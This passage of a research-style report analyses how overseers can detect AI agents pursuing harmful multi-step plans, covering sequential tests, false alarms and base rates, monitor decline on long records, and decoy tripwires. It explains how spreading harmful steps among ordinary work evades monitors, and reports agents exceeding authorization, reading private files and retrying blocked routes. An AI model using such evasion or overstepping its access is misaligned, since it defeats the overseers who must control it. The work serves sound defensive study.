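Here *α* is the false-alarm rate per step, and *D* measures how much suspicious scores differ from honest ones. For normally distributed scores, *D* is *μ*²/2. If the overseer accepts one false alarm per 10,000 steps, and suspicious steps score one standard deviation above the honest average (*μ* = 1), the delay is 9.21/0.5, or about 18 steps. In an unbroken 40-step plan, the alarm would come a little before the halfway point. A 4-step plan would end before the alarm unless its steps scored more than about 2.1 standard deviations above the honest average.

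If the agent spread the 40 steps evenly over a 500-step job instead of taking them in an unbroken run, the average score would rise by only 0.08, and a test for that rise would take about 2,900 steps to raise an alarm, nearly six times the length of the job. With CUSUM set for *μ* = 1, each honest step lowers the total by half a point on average and each suspicious step raises it by the same amount, so the total builds up steadily only while more than half of the steps are suspicious. Ordinary work between suspicious steps can therefore cancel the advantage a long plan gives the detector, even if the agent isn't trying to hide anything.

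A Shewhart chart, the simpler alternative, judges each observation on its own, whereas CUSUM also uses earlier observations. According to figures from JMP, which makes statistical software, CUSUM at a typical factory setting takes about 10 samples to detect a shift of one standard deviation, while a Shewhart chart takes 44. CUSUM also gives fewer false alarms (one per 465 samples, compared with one per 370). For a shift of three standard deviations, the Shewhart chart is slightly faster. Neither chart would suit an overseer of agents at these settings, because even CUSUM's rate of one false alarm per 465 steps would set off an alarm in about two-thirds of honest 500-step runs.

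Two studies have compared similar rules on the output of AI models, and they disagree about how much a sequential test adds. Sadhuka and colleagues trained a test that weighs the whole sequence of scores so far, and used it to predict when an agent would give a wrong answer. On one question-answering benchmark, with false alarms limited to 40%, it caught 78% of failing runs, while a threshold on single steps caught 36%. But the threshold's false alarm rate was only 12%, against 31% for the sequential test, so the comparison exaggerates the gap. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026, *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*) found that one fixed threshold was competitive with the same sequential test on mathematical problems and harmful chatbot replies, and raised alarms earlier. On the mathematical problems, the sequential test caught more wrong answers, but much later.

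The quality of the scores seems to matter more than the choice of rule. Schirmer and colleagues found that every rule did far better with a scoring model trained for the task than with a general-purpose one. No agent carried out a long harmful plan in either study, and some of the comparisons used false-alarm limits of 30% or 40%, which would be far too high for most overseers.

### False alarms in honest runs

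Longer runs give a monitor more chances to raise false alarms as well as more chances to detect misbehaviour. If a monitor wrongly flags each honest step with probability *f*, its chance of flagging an honest run of *n* steps at least once is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step, it flags 39% of honest 500-step runs and 99% of honest 5,000-step runs. To flag only 1% of honest runs, it must raise no more than one false alarm per 50,000 steps for 500-step runs, or one per 500,000 steps for 5,000-step runs.

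Treating steps as independent overstates the share of honest runs flagged, just as it overstates the chance of detection. If the same number of false alarms all came from a tenth of the honest runs, such as jobs in which the agent legitimately handles passwords, the monitor would flag about 10% of honest 500-step runs instead of 39%. An overseer could then set separate thresholds for those jobs.

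Longer records make detection harder if the false alarm rate is held steady, because the monitor's threshold has to rise. If the monitor in the 55% example works by flagging single steps in a 500-step record, and 1% of honest runs are flagged, then *u* and *v* correspond to necessary steps that score 1.8 standard deviations above average and slips that score 4.1 above it. If the record grows to 5,000 steps, keeping the share of honest runs flagged at 1% requires a higher threshold, which reduces *u* from 1% to 0.2% and *v* from 50% to 31%. The chance of catching the same 40-step plan falls from 55% to 29%. The detection formula still holds, but the overseer has to measure *u* and *v* at the threshold required for the record's length.

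Sadhuka and colleagues control false alarms more directly by defining the false-alarm rate over the whole run, as the chance that the alarm ever sounds during a run that was fine. To set the threshold, the overseer takes a sample of honest runs, notes the highest score in each, and picks a level that few of those scores exceed. This method doesn't assume that steps are independent, because each run contributes only one number, but it does assume that future runs will resemble the sample.

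It also requires many honest runs. By Sadhuka and colleagues' formula, an overseer needs at least 299 to be 95% confident that the monitor flags no more than 1% of honest runs. For a limit of one honest run in 10,000, the minimum is about 30,000. With fewer runs than the minimum, their procedure sets the threshold at infinity, so the monitor never flags a run.

### How many alerts are real

Even a 1% false-alarm rate can produce far more false alerts than real ones if harmful runs are rare. Suppose one run in 10,000 is harmful, and the monitor catches 55% of harmful runs and flags 1% of honest ones. In 10,000 runs, it would raise about 100 false alerts and an average of 0.55 real ones, so about 1 alert in 180 would be real. If a reviewer needs half an hour to check each alert, finding one harmful run would take about 90 hours, and the monitor would still miss 45% of harmful runs. With 4-step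 plans, the monitor catches only 8% of harmful runs, so about 1 alert in 1,300 would be real.

This is the base-rate problem, which Axelsson (2000) brought to the attention of computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. People tend to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forget how rare the event is. Axelsson imagined a small computer network that produced a million log records a day, about 20 of them from two intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged one record in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real.

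He concluded that the limiting factor for a detector is how well it suppresses false alarms, more than how well it recognises intrusions. The same holds in the example with AI agents:

| Monitor | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|
| Catches 55% of harmful runs, flags 1% of honest runs | 1 in 180 |
| Catches 100%, flags 1% | 1 in 100 |
| Catches 55%, flags 0.1% | 1 in 19 |
| Catches 55%, flags 0.01% | 1 in 3 |

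Raising detection from 55% to 100% would less than double the share of alerts that are real, while cutting false alarms tenfold would raise it almost tenfold. A long plan therefore has limited benefit if the overseer uses it only to detect more misbehaviour.

Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may also stop taking them seriously. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but he drew on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships, which suggested that most operators would lose faith in an alarm system well before half of its alarms were false. If that applies to people who review agents' records, all four monitors in the table would fail in practice, since about two in three alerts from even the best one are false.

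The base rate is the least certain number in the calculation. Axelsson called his figures subjective, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how often AI agents pursue harmful plans. If the rate were one run in a million, about 1 in 18,000 alerts from the monitor in the first row would be correct. The same monitor can also have a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step and 39% per run, so a published rate is of little use without its unit and the length of the records.

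The absence of an alert lowers the chance that a run contains a harmful plan, but that chance is low mainly because harmful runs are rare. In the example, it falls from 1 in 10,000 before the monitor reads the run to about 1 in 22,000 afterwards.

Overseers can wait for more evidence before acting on an alert. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a later response to the base-rate problem, proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond to signals. One simple policy of this general kind is to wait for a second alert in the same run. If alerts are independent, about 1 honest run in 20,000 will produce two false ones, and more than a quarter of the runs with two alerts will be harmful. But waiting lowers the detection rate from 55% to 19% for the 40-step plan, and from 8% to 0.3% for the 4-step plan, which has fewer chances to set off the monitor twice.

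Most of the gain disappears if false alerts cluster. Suppose that one in five of the honest runs that trigger an alert triggers a second, because something unusual but legitimate about the job keeps setting off the monitor. Requiring two alerts then raises the share of flagged runs that are harmful only from 1 in 180 to about 1 in 106, and the overseer loses about two-thirds of the detections of 40-step plans. A second alert is much more informative if it comes from a different kind of evidence, such as a tripwire, than if the same oddity sets off the same monitor again.

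## Checking whether monitors do better or worse on long records

The detection formula holds for long records only if *u* and *v*, the monitor's chances of flagging a necessary step or a slip, stay the same as the record grows. Several studies from 2026 tested AI monitors on records of different lengths, and most found that at least some monitors did worse on the long ones. A smaller body of evidence suggests that hidden tasks are easier to detect when they take more steps. Much of the apparent conflict arises because researchers sometimes lengthened the harmless work around a plan and sometimes the plan itself.

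### Varying plan length and record length separately

Comparing a monitor's results on short and long runs from ordinary use reveals little about the effect of length. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026) point out in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* that length in natural records varies along with task difficulty, error type and error position. Any of these could explain a change in accuracy.

*Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025), a report from the software company Chroma, isolated the effect of length by giving language models simple tasks, such as copying out repeated words, and changing only the amount of text. Performance still fell as the text grew, often unevenly. The models are now old and the tasks are very different from spotting sabotage, but a test of monitors can use the same approach.

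A tester can vary record length by adding harmless work around one harmful plan. To vary plan length, the tester uses versions of the plan that do the same harm in fewer or more steps, and adjusts the amount of harmless work to keep the record length the same. Combining the plans from the earlier example with two record lengths gives four conditions. The table shows the plan's share of the record in each.

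| | Record of 500 steps | Record of 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 4-step plan | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| 40-step plan | 8% | 0.8% |

Reading across a row shows how much harder detection gets with extra harmless work, and reading down a column shows how much easier it gets with a longer plan. The 4-step plan in the short record and the 40-step plan in the long one make up the same share of their records, so comparing them shows what happens when a plan grows in proportion to the job.

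*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) provides material for part of such a test. It includes 582 simulated harmful jobs, each given to an agent through three to thirteen requests, with a median of seven. A second version of these jobs adds a harmless request in about half of the gaps between the harmful ones. A typical job has six gaps, so it gains about three harmless requests while the plan stays the same. That is a small increase, but a tester could add many more harmless requests.

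Each condition also needs honest runs of the same length to measure false alarms, because a monitor that flags everything has a miss rate of zero. Han and colleagues account for both kinds of error by building pairs of records that are identical except for one action, which is correct in one record and wrong in the other. They score a monitor by the share of wrong records it catches minus the share of correct records it rejects. A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that rejects both kinds equally often scores 0.

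The tester should report misses and false alarms at the threshold the overseer uses, and again after resetting the threshold for each record length to give the same false-alarm rate. If the monitor does worse on long records only at the overseer's threshold, its scores shift up or down with length, and resetting the threshold will correct for this. If it also does worse after the reset, it is less able to tell harmful records from harmless ones when they are long.

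Small samples can easily give the wrong answer. If each condition uses different runs, a tester needs about 200 harmful runs per condition for an 80% chance of noticing that detection has fallen from 90% to 80%. With 20 runs, a monitor that catches 16 could have a true detection rate from about 56% to 94%. Testers should also place the plan at several points in the record, since monitors may read the beginning, middle and end with different accuracy. They should give lengths in both steps and tokens (the word fragments that AI models read), because one step may return a single line and another an entire file.

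### The same harm in a longer record

Records from coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens, but earlier tests of monitors rarely included any longer than 100,000. *Classifier Context Rot* (Martin and Roger) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on much longer ones. Each model read a whole record and said whether it contained harmful actions. In the main test, a coding agent disabled a firewall, and the record contained either that action alone or 800,000 tokens of harmless activity followed by that action. The monitors missed the harmful action 2 to 30 times more often in the long version.

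These ratios describe how much misses increased, so a larger ratio does not necessarily mean a worse monitor on long records. Misses cannot exceed 100%, so a monitor whose misses rose thirtyfold must have missed no more than about 3% of the short records. If its misses rose from 1% to 30%, it would still catch most harmful actions, whereas a monitor whose misses only doubled, from 40% to 80%, would miss most of them.

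Martin and Roger adjusted each model's instructions until it flagged fewer than 2% of harmless records. They did not measure the false-alarm rates precisely, and they trust comparisons between record lengths for one model more than comparisons between models. The study is therefore strong evidence that monitors miss more misbehaviour as records get longer, but it cannot show how much of that increase a different threshold would remove.

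The monitors did worst when the harmful action was in the middle of the record. A monitor without extended reasoning caught only 5% of cases when 500,000 tokens of harmless activity came before the action and 100,000 came after. Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning also got worse, but by much less.

Martin and Roger recovered part of the loss by inserting a note after every tool call reminding the monitor to look for harmful actions. The notes helped it find obvious ones, but not the subtler firewall cases when they had 300,000 tokens of harmless activity on each side. Having the monitor read the record at several points during the run also helped, because it sometimes saw the harmful action while that action was still recent. Additional training was less successful. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on examples with one harmful line did much better on similar examples, but showed no statistically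 significant improvement on the firewall cases.

The monitors could recognise the obvious actions when the record stopped right after them, so they evidently missed them in longer records because they failed to pick them out from everything else. All the harmful actions fell within a short part of the record, so the experiment measures how adding harmless work affects the detection of a short plan. Martin and Roger suggest that harm spread across the whole record could be even harder to detect, but they did not test this.

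Longer records can also raise suspicion of honest agents. *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) uses a task from SHADE-Arena, a 2025 collection of tests of sabotage and its detection. In the task, an agent reads a user's emails to find out what she owes her friends, then pays them. The researchers added irrelevant email and file searches until some records passed 50,000 tokens. They made harmful and harmless versions that differed only in the violation, such as a payment to the wrong person. Seven Claude models then scored each record's suspiciousness from 1 to 5.

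Yang and colleagues measured the gap between the average scores of harmful and harmless records. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap was reasonable in shorter records for some violations but close to zero above 50,000 tokens. According to the paper's abstract, monitors gave harmless records higher scores than harmful ones beyond 30,000 tokens, but the results section reports only that the scores no longer separated the two. They think that monitors which lose track of what has happened rate records as suspicious by default. If so, an overseer would get more false alarms as records grew longer, and raising the threshold to reduce them would make the monitor miss more harmful records.

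The evidence for this is weaker than for the rise in misses. The researchers made only 20 records for each combination of length and position. For one type of violation, with the harm spread over several actions, the added searches made up just 6% of the longest records, so those records must have differed from the short ones in other ways too. Claude Haiku 4.5 also refused to assess at least 80% of the records with that violation at every length, apparently because it mistook the question for a request for help with money laundering. A tester should count such refusals as misses, or an unusable monitor could appear accurate on the few records it does assess.

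Some models lose much more accuracy on long records than others. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) asked monitors to decide whether a service had leaked one customer's data to another. In the main length test, monitors saw two runs of the same request and had an explicit rule for comparing them. As the records grew from 2 turns to 64, balanced accuracy (the average of the share of leaks caught and the share of clean cases passed) fell by up to 39 points for two of the seven models. For the other five, it stayed about level or rose by up to 9 points.

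The average over all seven models fell smoothly, but no individual model declined that way. The two that failed on long records were nearly perfect on short ones, so an overseer could not have predicted the failure from their short-record results. Comparing one value across two runs is much easier than searching an open-ended record for sabotage, so the five stable models might still fail at the harder task. But their results show that more text alone need not make a monitor worse.

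Xu also tested monitors on single runs whose text was equally likely with or without a leak. Accuracy stayed between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length. Extra text does not help when none of it carries evidence, which corresponds to setting *u* and *v* to zero in the detection formula.

### Reviewing several planned actions at once

Some monitors approve an agent's actions before it carries them out. They can review actions one at a time or in batches, and batching takes less compute because the monitor reads its instructions and the background only once per batch. Han and colleagues tested batches of one, two, three, five and eight actions with six AI judges. The agent's tasks came from a simulated online shop and from AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. In each faulty batch, only the last action was wrong, and it was one the software would have accepted, such as cancelling another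 customer's order.

The results for three of the judges on the shop tasks were:

| Judge | Actions per review | Faulty batches caught | Correct batches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 76.5% | 42% |
| | 2 | 79.5% | 19% |
| | 8 | 97% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 98.5% | 3% |
| | 2 | 100% | 19% |
| | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 95.5% | 10% |
| | 2 | 100% | 29% |
| | 8 | 100% | 100% |

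By eight actions, two of these three judges rejected every batch and the third rejected almost every one, so their results on faulty batches alone would make longer reviews look better than they are. On both sets of tasks, all six judges were best at telling correct batches from faulty ones when they reviewed one or two actions. The decline was less extreme on AppWorld, where Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 31% of correct one-action batches and 69.5% of correct eight-action batches, while the share of faulty batches it caught barely changed.

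The judges also gave a probability of error, so that different thresholds could be tested. A new threshold did not help on the shop tasks, because the judges had become worse at ranking faulty batches above correct ones. On AppWorld, the larger judges showed no clear loss in ranking, so much of their problem could be that they had become more likely to reject. A new threshold still recovered only part of the advantage of reviewing one action at a time.

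Much of the trouble came from missing information, so the experiment is limited evidence about reading finished records. The judge has to assess the last action in a batch of eight without the results of the first seven, because the agent has not carried them out yet. When Han and colleagues repeated the test with Llama-3.3-70B and supplied those results, the share of correct eight-action batches it rejected on the shop tasks fell from 94% to 29%. Supplying meaningless text instead made no difference. On AppWorld, supplying the results removed only 38% of the rise in rejections, and the researchers could not explain the rest.

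A monitor that reads a stored record has the results of each action, so it should be less affected by this problem. Monitors should be given these results, and their false alarms should be measured at the batch size they will use. The false-alarm figures for the shop tasks come from only 31 correct batches, so GPT-5.6 Sol's true rate, measured at 10%, could be anywhere from about 2% to 26%.

### Whether the first alert comes at the right time

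A monitor can also flag a harmful run for the wrong reason, before the agent has done anything harmful. Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, tested for this with simulated runs by coding agents. They marked the step at which each harmful run first departed from its assignment and defined the early-intervention rate as:

detected harmful runs whose first alert comes at that step or within the next three ÷ all detected harmful runs

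The rate excludes runs the monitor missed, so a monitor could have a high rate while missing most harmful runs. A first alert before the departure does not count as a success.

For an AI judge based on GPT-4.1-mini, the rate was 0.71 on runs of 3 to 8 steps, 0.59 on runs of 9 to 14 steps and 0.47 on runs of 15 to 20 steps. Alerts at random steps would also land in the four-step window far less often on longer runs, because the window covers half of an 8-step run but only a fifth of a 20-step run. The judge's advantage over random timing may therefore not have shrunk, even though the falling rate looks like much worse timing.

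The amount of text can't have been the problem either, since the judge read only the current step and the five before it. More likely, false alarms accumulate over the harmless steps before the departure, and longer runs usually have more of these steps. The judge flagged 36% of harmless runs in the set used for the length comparison. Its early-intervention rate was also lower when the departure came in the last quarter of a run (0.49) than in the first (0.68), which fits this explanation.

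On a separate set of 216 runs made from new incident templates, the same judge caught 95% of harmful runs, flagged 5.6% of harmless ones and had an early-intervention rate of 0.89. Felicia and colleagues did not break those results down by length. The paper's figures show that timely alerts are harder to achieve in longer runs, but not how misses or false alarms change with length.

Pramod and colleagues use a stricter measure that also counts missed runs. A monitor gets credit only if its first alert falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the action that completes the harm. This period had a median length of 10 messages in jobs spread over several requests, compared with 2 when the harmful instruction was planted in material the agent read. Every monitor still did poorly at placing its first alert within the longer period, even though the best approach ranked harmful records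 from these multi-request jobs above harmless ones about 95% of the time. A long plan can therefore give a monitor enough evidence to classify the finished record but no clear point at which to intervene.

### Whether plan length explains the disagreement

The evidence that long plans make misbehaviour easier to detect comes from hidden tasks that take more work. In *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026) found that hidden tasks requiring more reasoning or more steps were easier to detect than simple ones. The study that introduced SHADE-Arena likewise reported that agents gave themselves away in long runs. A hidden task that needs more steps lengthens both the plan and the record, whereas most of the studies with unfavourable results lengthened the record around an unchanged violation.

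| Study | What became longer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Martin and Roger | Harmless activity around one harmful action | Misses rose 2 to 30 times |
| Yang and colleagues | Mostly harmless activity around a violation | Scores of harmful and harmless records converged |
| Xu | Activity around one leaked value | Two of seven models got worse |
| Han and colleagues | Batch of planned actions with one error | Judges rejected more correct batches |
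| Felicia and colleagues | Whole run, often including its harmful part | Fewer alerts came at the right time |
| Studies of longer hidden tasks | Plan and record | Detection became easier |

The distinction between plan length and record length accounts for most of this pattern, and it agrees with the dilution formula, in which added harmless steps weaken the evidence and added suspicious steps strengthen it. This explanation is not yet established, because none of these studies varied the two lengths independently. Longer hidden tasks also tend to be harder, so an agent may reveal more because it has to work through a difficult problem in writing. In that case, it might reveal no more in forty easy steps than in four.

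If the explanation is right, the overseer has to compare how fast *k* grows with how fast *u* falls as records get longer. When *u* is small and the agent makes no slips, the chance of detection depends mainly on *k* × *u*. Suppose *u* is 1%. The monitor then catches a 40-step plan 33% of the time. If extra harmless work halves *u*, the chance falls to 18%, and the plan would have to double to 80 steps to bring it back to 33%. The plan would become easier to catch only if it grew beyond 80 steps.

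If the harmful steps are conspicuous, a long plan could contain enough of them to offset even the largest decline in detection that Martin and Roger measured. A monitor that misses 3% of harmful actions in short records and 90% in long ones would still catch a long plan with 40 such actions more than 98% of the time, if it had an independent 10% chance of noticing each. But independence is especially doubtful for a model that reads the whole record and gives only one verdict.

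### Reading long records in pieces

An overseer can divide the record into segments of constant length and have the monitor judge each one separately, so that each harmful step appears among a limited number of harmless ones. In Felicia and colleagues' length comparison set, the judge's early-intervention rate was 0.52 when it was given only the current step, 0.59 when it was also given the previous five, and 0.55 when it was given the full history. Some context helped, but the full history helped less than the previous five steps did, even in runs of no more than 20 steps.

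A monitor that reads a record in segments has more chances to raise a false alarm when the record is longer. Dividing a 5,000-step record into 50-step segments gives 100 verdicts. If errors in different segments are independent, the monitor can wrongly flag only about one segment in 10,000 to keep false alarms to 1% of honest runs. A monitor that looks accurate on short passages may have a much higher error rate than that.

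Splitting a record into segments also separates steps that are suspicious only in combination, such as reading a confidential file at step 100 and sending a message at step 4,000. The overseer can reduce this problem by carrying a summary from one segment to the next. Yang and colleagues tried a related method, in which one model extracted relevant facts from the full record into a ledger and a second model judged only the ledger. Above 50,000 tokens, this raised the gap between scores for harmful and harmless records from about zero to more than 1.5 points on the five-point scale for most types of violation.

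That improvement probably overstates what an overseer would achieve. The researchers wrote separate extraction instructions for each type of violation, which gave the first model guidance on what sort of fact might matter. An overseer who does not know the plan could not give that guidance. In some cases, the ledger's neutral wording also made harmful actions look innocent to the second model. The weakest model gained little on the more complex violations.

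Specific instructions can help monitors a great deal, even on short records. In one of Xu's tests, the leaked value was plainly of the wrong kind, such as a blood type where an address should have been. Seven models averaged 59% balanced accuracy on this test, and 84% when Xu added an instruction to check whether the value suited the field. This suggests that overseers should give monitors a list of concrete things to check, although a list covers only the kinds of harm that somebody has thought of.

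Xu and Pramod et al. both cite a control study in which a monitor that tracked accumulating suspicion outperformed monitors that were merely given more history. Such a monitor could use a plan's length without rereading the entire record each time. The overseer would still need to test it on honest jobs of the same length, because harmless oddities accumulate too.

### How many alerts reviewers confirm

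Test results can make alerts look more trustworthy than they would be in use. Felicia and colleagues estimate that about 60% of their judge's alerts would be correct if 8.1% of runs were harmful, the share they chose for their test set and consider conservative. If only one run in 10,000 were harmful, as assumed in the earlier example, about 1 alert in 590 would be correct at the same detection and false-alarm rates.

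Longer runs would probably reduce the share further. The judge flagged 5.6% of harmless runs in a test where runs had at most 20 steps and averaged about 13 across the full dataset. If false alarms occurred independently at the same rate per step, the judge would flag about nine in ten harmless 500-step runs. The figure would be lower if false alarms clustered in the same runs, but an overseer could not count on it staying near 5.6%.

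Figures from actual use are scarce. The data company Snowflake has reported 610 flagged sessions, of which 21 were confirmed cases, or about 1 in 29. These are the vendor's own data. At that rate, a reviewer's workload would be manageable if each check took a few minutes, but heavy if each took half an hour, since finding each confirmed case would then take more than 14 hours.

The share of alerts that are confirmed depends on how common harmful sessions are, as well as on the monitor. A monitor with the detection and false-alarm rates from StepShield's separate test would produce the same 1 in 29 if about one session in 480 were harmful. This share also leaves out harmful sessions the monitor never flagged. To estimate those, an overseer has to plant test plans of known length among real records, or have people review a random sample of sessions that raised no alert.

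## Placing tripwires and choosing what to audit

A tripwire doesn't become less accurate as the agent's record grows, because it doesn't rely on reading the record. Its chance of being triggered depends on how many things the agent touches. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a user asked Gemini 3.8 Flash to find this quarter's target figure in its workspace. The agent listed the computer's running processes, searched the home directory outside its workspace and read a private finance file there, and it continued until it ran out of steps. An agent that searches this widely could easily open a decoy.

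### How often a wandering agent touches a decoy

Suppose an overseer hides 5 decoys among 1,000 files, and the agent opens *m* of the files without favouring or avoiding the decoys. The agent misses any one decoy with probability 1 − *m*/1,000, so the chance that it touches at least one is about:

1 − (1 − *m*/1,000)^5

An agent that opens 60 files touches a decoy about 27% of the time, and one that opens 4 files does so about 2% of the time. The chance depends on how many files the agent opens rather than on the length of its plan, so a 40-step plan that opens only 4 files is as hard to catch this way as a 4-step plan that opens 4. Mistakes can raise the chance, because an agent that searches the wrong folder opens files it didn't need.

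It takes many decoys to catch an agent that goes directly to the files it needs. Ten decoys would raise the two figures to 46% and 4%. About 160 of the 1,000 files would have to be decoys to give an even chance of catching the agent that opens four files.

A decoy alert shows that an agent opened the file but not why, and an honest agent that opens 60 files has the same 27% chance of touching a decoy as a harmful agent that does the same. If one run in 10,000 is harmful, as assumed earlier, and the harmful agent and 1% of honest agents each open 60 files, 10,000 runs would produce about 27 alerts from honest agents and 0.27 from harmful ones. Only about 1 alert in 100 would then point to a harmful plan. An alert is strong evidence of a harmful plan only if the tripwire is somewhere honest agents rarely go.

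The overseer could wait for the agent to touch a second decoy before raising an alert. In the example, this reduces the chance of an alert from 27% to 3% for the agent that opens 60 files, and from 2% to about 1 in 8,000 for the one that opens four. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (Mehrani, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) models this choice mathematically for employees who misuse their access. In the model, waiting for more touches reduces false accusations if the number of decoys and the watching time are fixed, but this advantage can disappear if the overseer adds decoys or watches for longer to restore the target detection rate. Raising the alarm at the first touch can be the best policy in the model when undetected harm is far worse than a false accusation. That is often true for an overseer worried about sabotage, provided that an alert leads only to a quick review.

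### Where to put decoys

Some files are more likely targets than others, so an overseer can do better than placing decoys at random. Security staff have long used planted information against insiders. The survey *Insight into Insiders and IT* (2018) traces the "honeytoken", fake information inside a real system, to work from 2003 that included placing false emails in mailboxes to catch spies. In *Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents*, Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues later proposed planting decoys on a large scale. A good decoy should be easy for an intruder to find but not get in the way of legitimate users, and these aims conflict.

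*Towards Effective Masquerade Attack Detection* (Ben Salem, 2012) measured both. In one study, 52 computer science students planted 10, 20, 30 or 40 decoy documents on their own computers, and software recorded how often they opened one by accident over about a week. In another, 40 volunteers played intruders looking for personal information on a lab computer.

| Decoys planted | Accidental touches by 13 owners | Touches by 10 intruders |
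|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 56 |
| 20 | 6 | 71 |
| 30 | 9 | 90 |
| 40 | 24 | 96 |

Going from 10 decoys to 40 multiplied accidental touches by twelve but less than doubled touches by intruders. Every intruder touched at least one decoy within ten minutes, however many were planted. Ben Salem judged 20 to be the best compromise.

Location greatly affected who touched the decoys. Owners never touched those in 25 of the 40 most popular locations, while the downloads and music folders produced the most false alarms. Media players probably caused many of the music folder's false alarms, because they open files while looking for new songs. One location caught 28 intruders and no owners, and several others caught only owners. Intruders were more likely to open a conspicuous file on the desktop than one elsewhere that better matched what they were looking for.

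These results probably overstate how well decoys would work against agents. The owners had planted the decoys themselves and knew which files they were, whereas an honest agent would not. Agents also search differently from the intruders, who made about 88% of their touches while browsing through folders by hand. An agent can search the text of 1,000 files with a single command, and if the tripwire responds whenever a program opens the file, every such search will set it off, much as the media players did. An overseer can avoid this by triggering the alert when an agent uses the decoy's contents, such as a fake password, rather than when it opens the file.

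Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested fake credentials on AI agents told to extract records from a mock service. At first the service had a real weakness with decoys beside it. In two sessions, one for each type of decoy, the agent used the weakness and never touched a decoy. Ghifiardi then replaced the weakness with a fake key, and a different model used the key in 19 of 20 sessions. Ghifiardi concludes that a decoy has to be on the route an intruder would take, rather than beside it.

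The decoy improved detection but had no measurable effect on prevention. With or without a decoy, agents extracted the records in all 20 sessions where the weakness was present and in none once it was gone. Putting the decoy on the route can also disrupt honest agents. In a further trial, an honest agent that already had the correct key in its instructions used the fake one instead and lost its access. In another, an honest agent running on a different model saw the fake key and left it alone. Ghifiardi used small models and a single target, so the trials show that honest agents can use a fake key, but not how often leading models would.

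Agents also react differently to decoys they recognise. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that attacking agents can recognise decoy systems and avoid them, but *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites a finding that agents keep acting on traps they say they have recognised. Before relying on a decoy, an overseer should therefore leave it in place during a few hundred honest jobs and count how often agents touch it.

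### Which events deserve an alert

Decoys only cover places that somebody thought of in advance. An overseer can also set alerts for certain kinds of logged events, but many events that look suspicious are common in honest runs.

One possible tripwire is an agent's attempt to get round a refusal. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that an agent working on public medical spending data had accessed Australia's Medicare website after its first route was blocked and it tried another. Chetan Arora, a cybersecurity academic at Monash University, told The Indian Express that the company's monitoring should have flagged the second attempt as a warning sign.

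Honest agents often run into refusals, and many try again. *LEANGUARD* (2026) reports tests in which a guard blocked tool calls that broke its rules during ordinary tasks. One small model made 271 blocked calls while attempting 141 distinct actions, or about 1.9 per action. When the guard explained its refusals, the figure fell to 1.4. Some agents then did what the rules required, such as getting the user's confirmation, and repeated the call successfully. In the locked-down environments of *Permission Denied* (2026), some tasks require operations that the policy forbids, so an honest attempt at them will be refused.

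An alert would avoid much of this noise if it ignored identical repeats and calls the agent makes after obtaining the missing approval. It would then mainly flag agents that try another route to the same forbidden result. Some agents do stop when refused. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) describes a harmless job, checking disk space, on a server that displayed a notice refusing access. Claude Code agents stopped even when their instructions said that the owner had authorised the check. Persistence is stronger evidence of misbehaviour when an agent reliably stops in honest work. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a cruder version of this rule already in use, which asks the user for permission after repeated attempts at blocked actions.

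Access outside the assignment is a more obvious warning sign, but it is also common. Zhang and colleagues gave four models 286 tasks that the agent could finish within its authority but that also gave it an opportunity to exceed it. Agents did so in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the model and the software around it. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that agents built with one coding framework read files outside their permitted boundary in 22% to 33% of runs, depending on the model. If an overseer flagged every run containing such an event, and 19.2% of honest runs contained one, 10,000 runs would produce about 1,900 alerts, and on the earlier assumption only one of those 10,000 runs would be harmful.

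Rates in everyday work could be lower, since Zhang and colleagues put agents under pressure to overstep. Rates also depend heavily on the set-up. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on harmless requests. The three that acted freely went out of scope in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model, whereas the one that asked before continuing did so in 0.2% to 4.5%. Stating the authorised scope in the request had an even stronger effect on Claude Code, reducing its rate from 17.1% to zero.

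Qu and colleagues regard that last result as a problem for test design, because a test that states the boundary no longer measures whether the agent can infer it. But written boundaries help an overseer. They reduce honest overreach, so the overreach that remains is better evidence of misbehaviour. They also give the monitor a definite rule to check, though Arora warned that many organisations leave their boundaries vague and unwritten. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) divides such boundaries into four parts that an overseer could write down for each assignment: the data the agent may read, the tools it may use, the objective it may pursue and when it should stop.

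An overseer may want to know about overreach even when there is no harmful plan behind it. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Both were overeager attempts to help. Such incidents deserve attention in proportion to the damage they could do, but they are weak evidence about the agent's intent.

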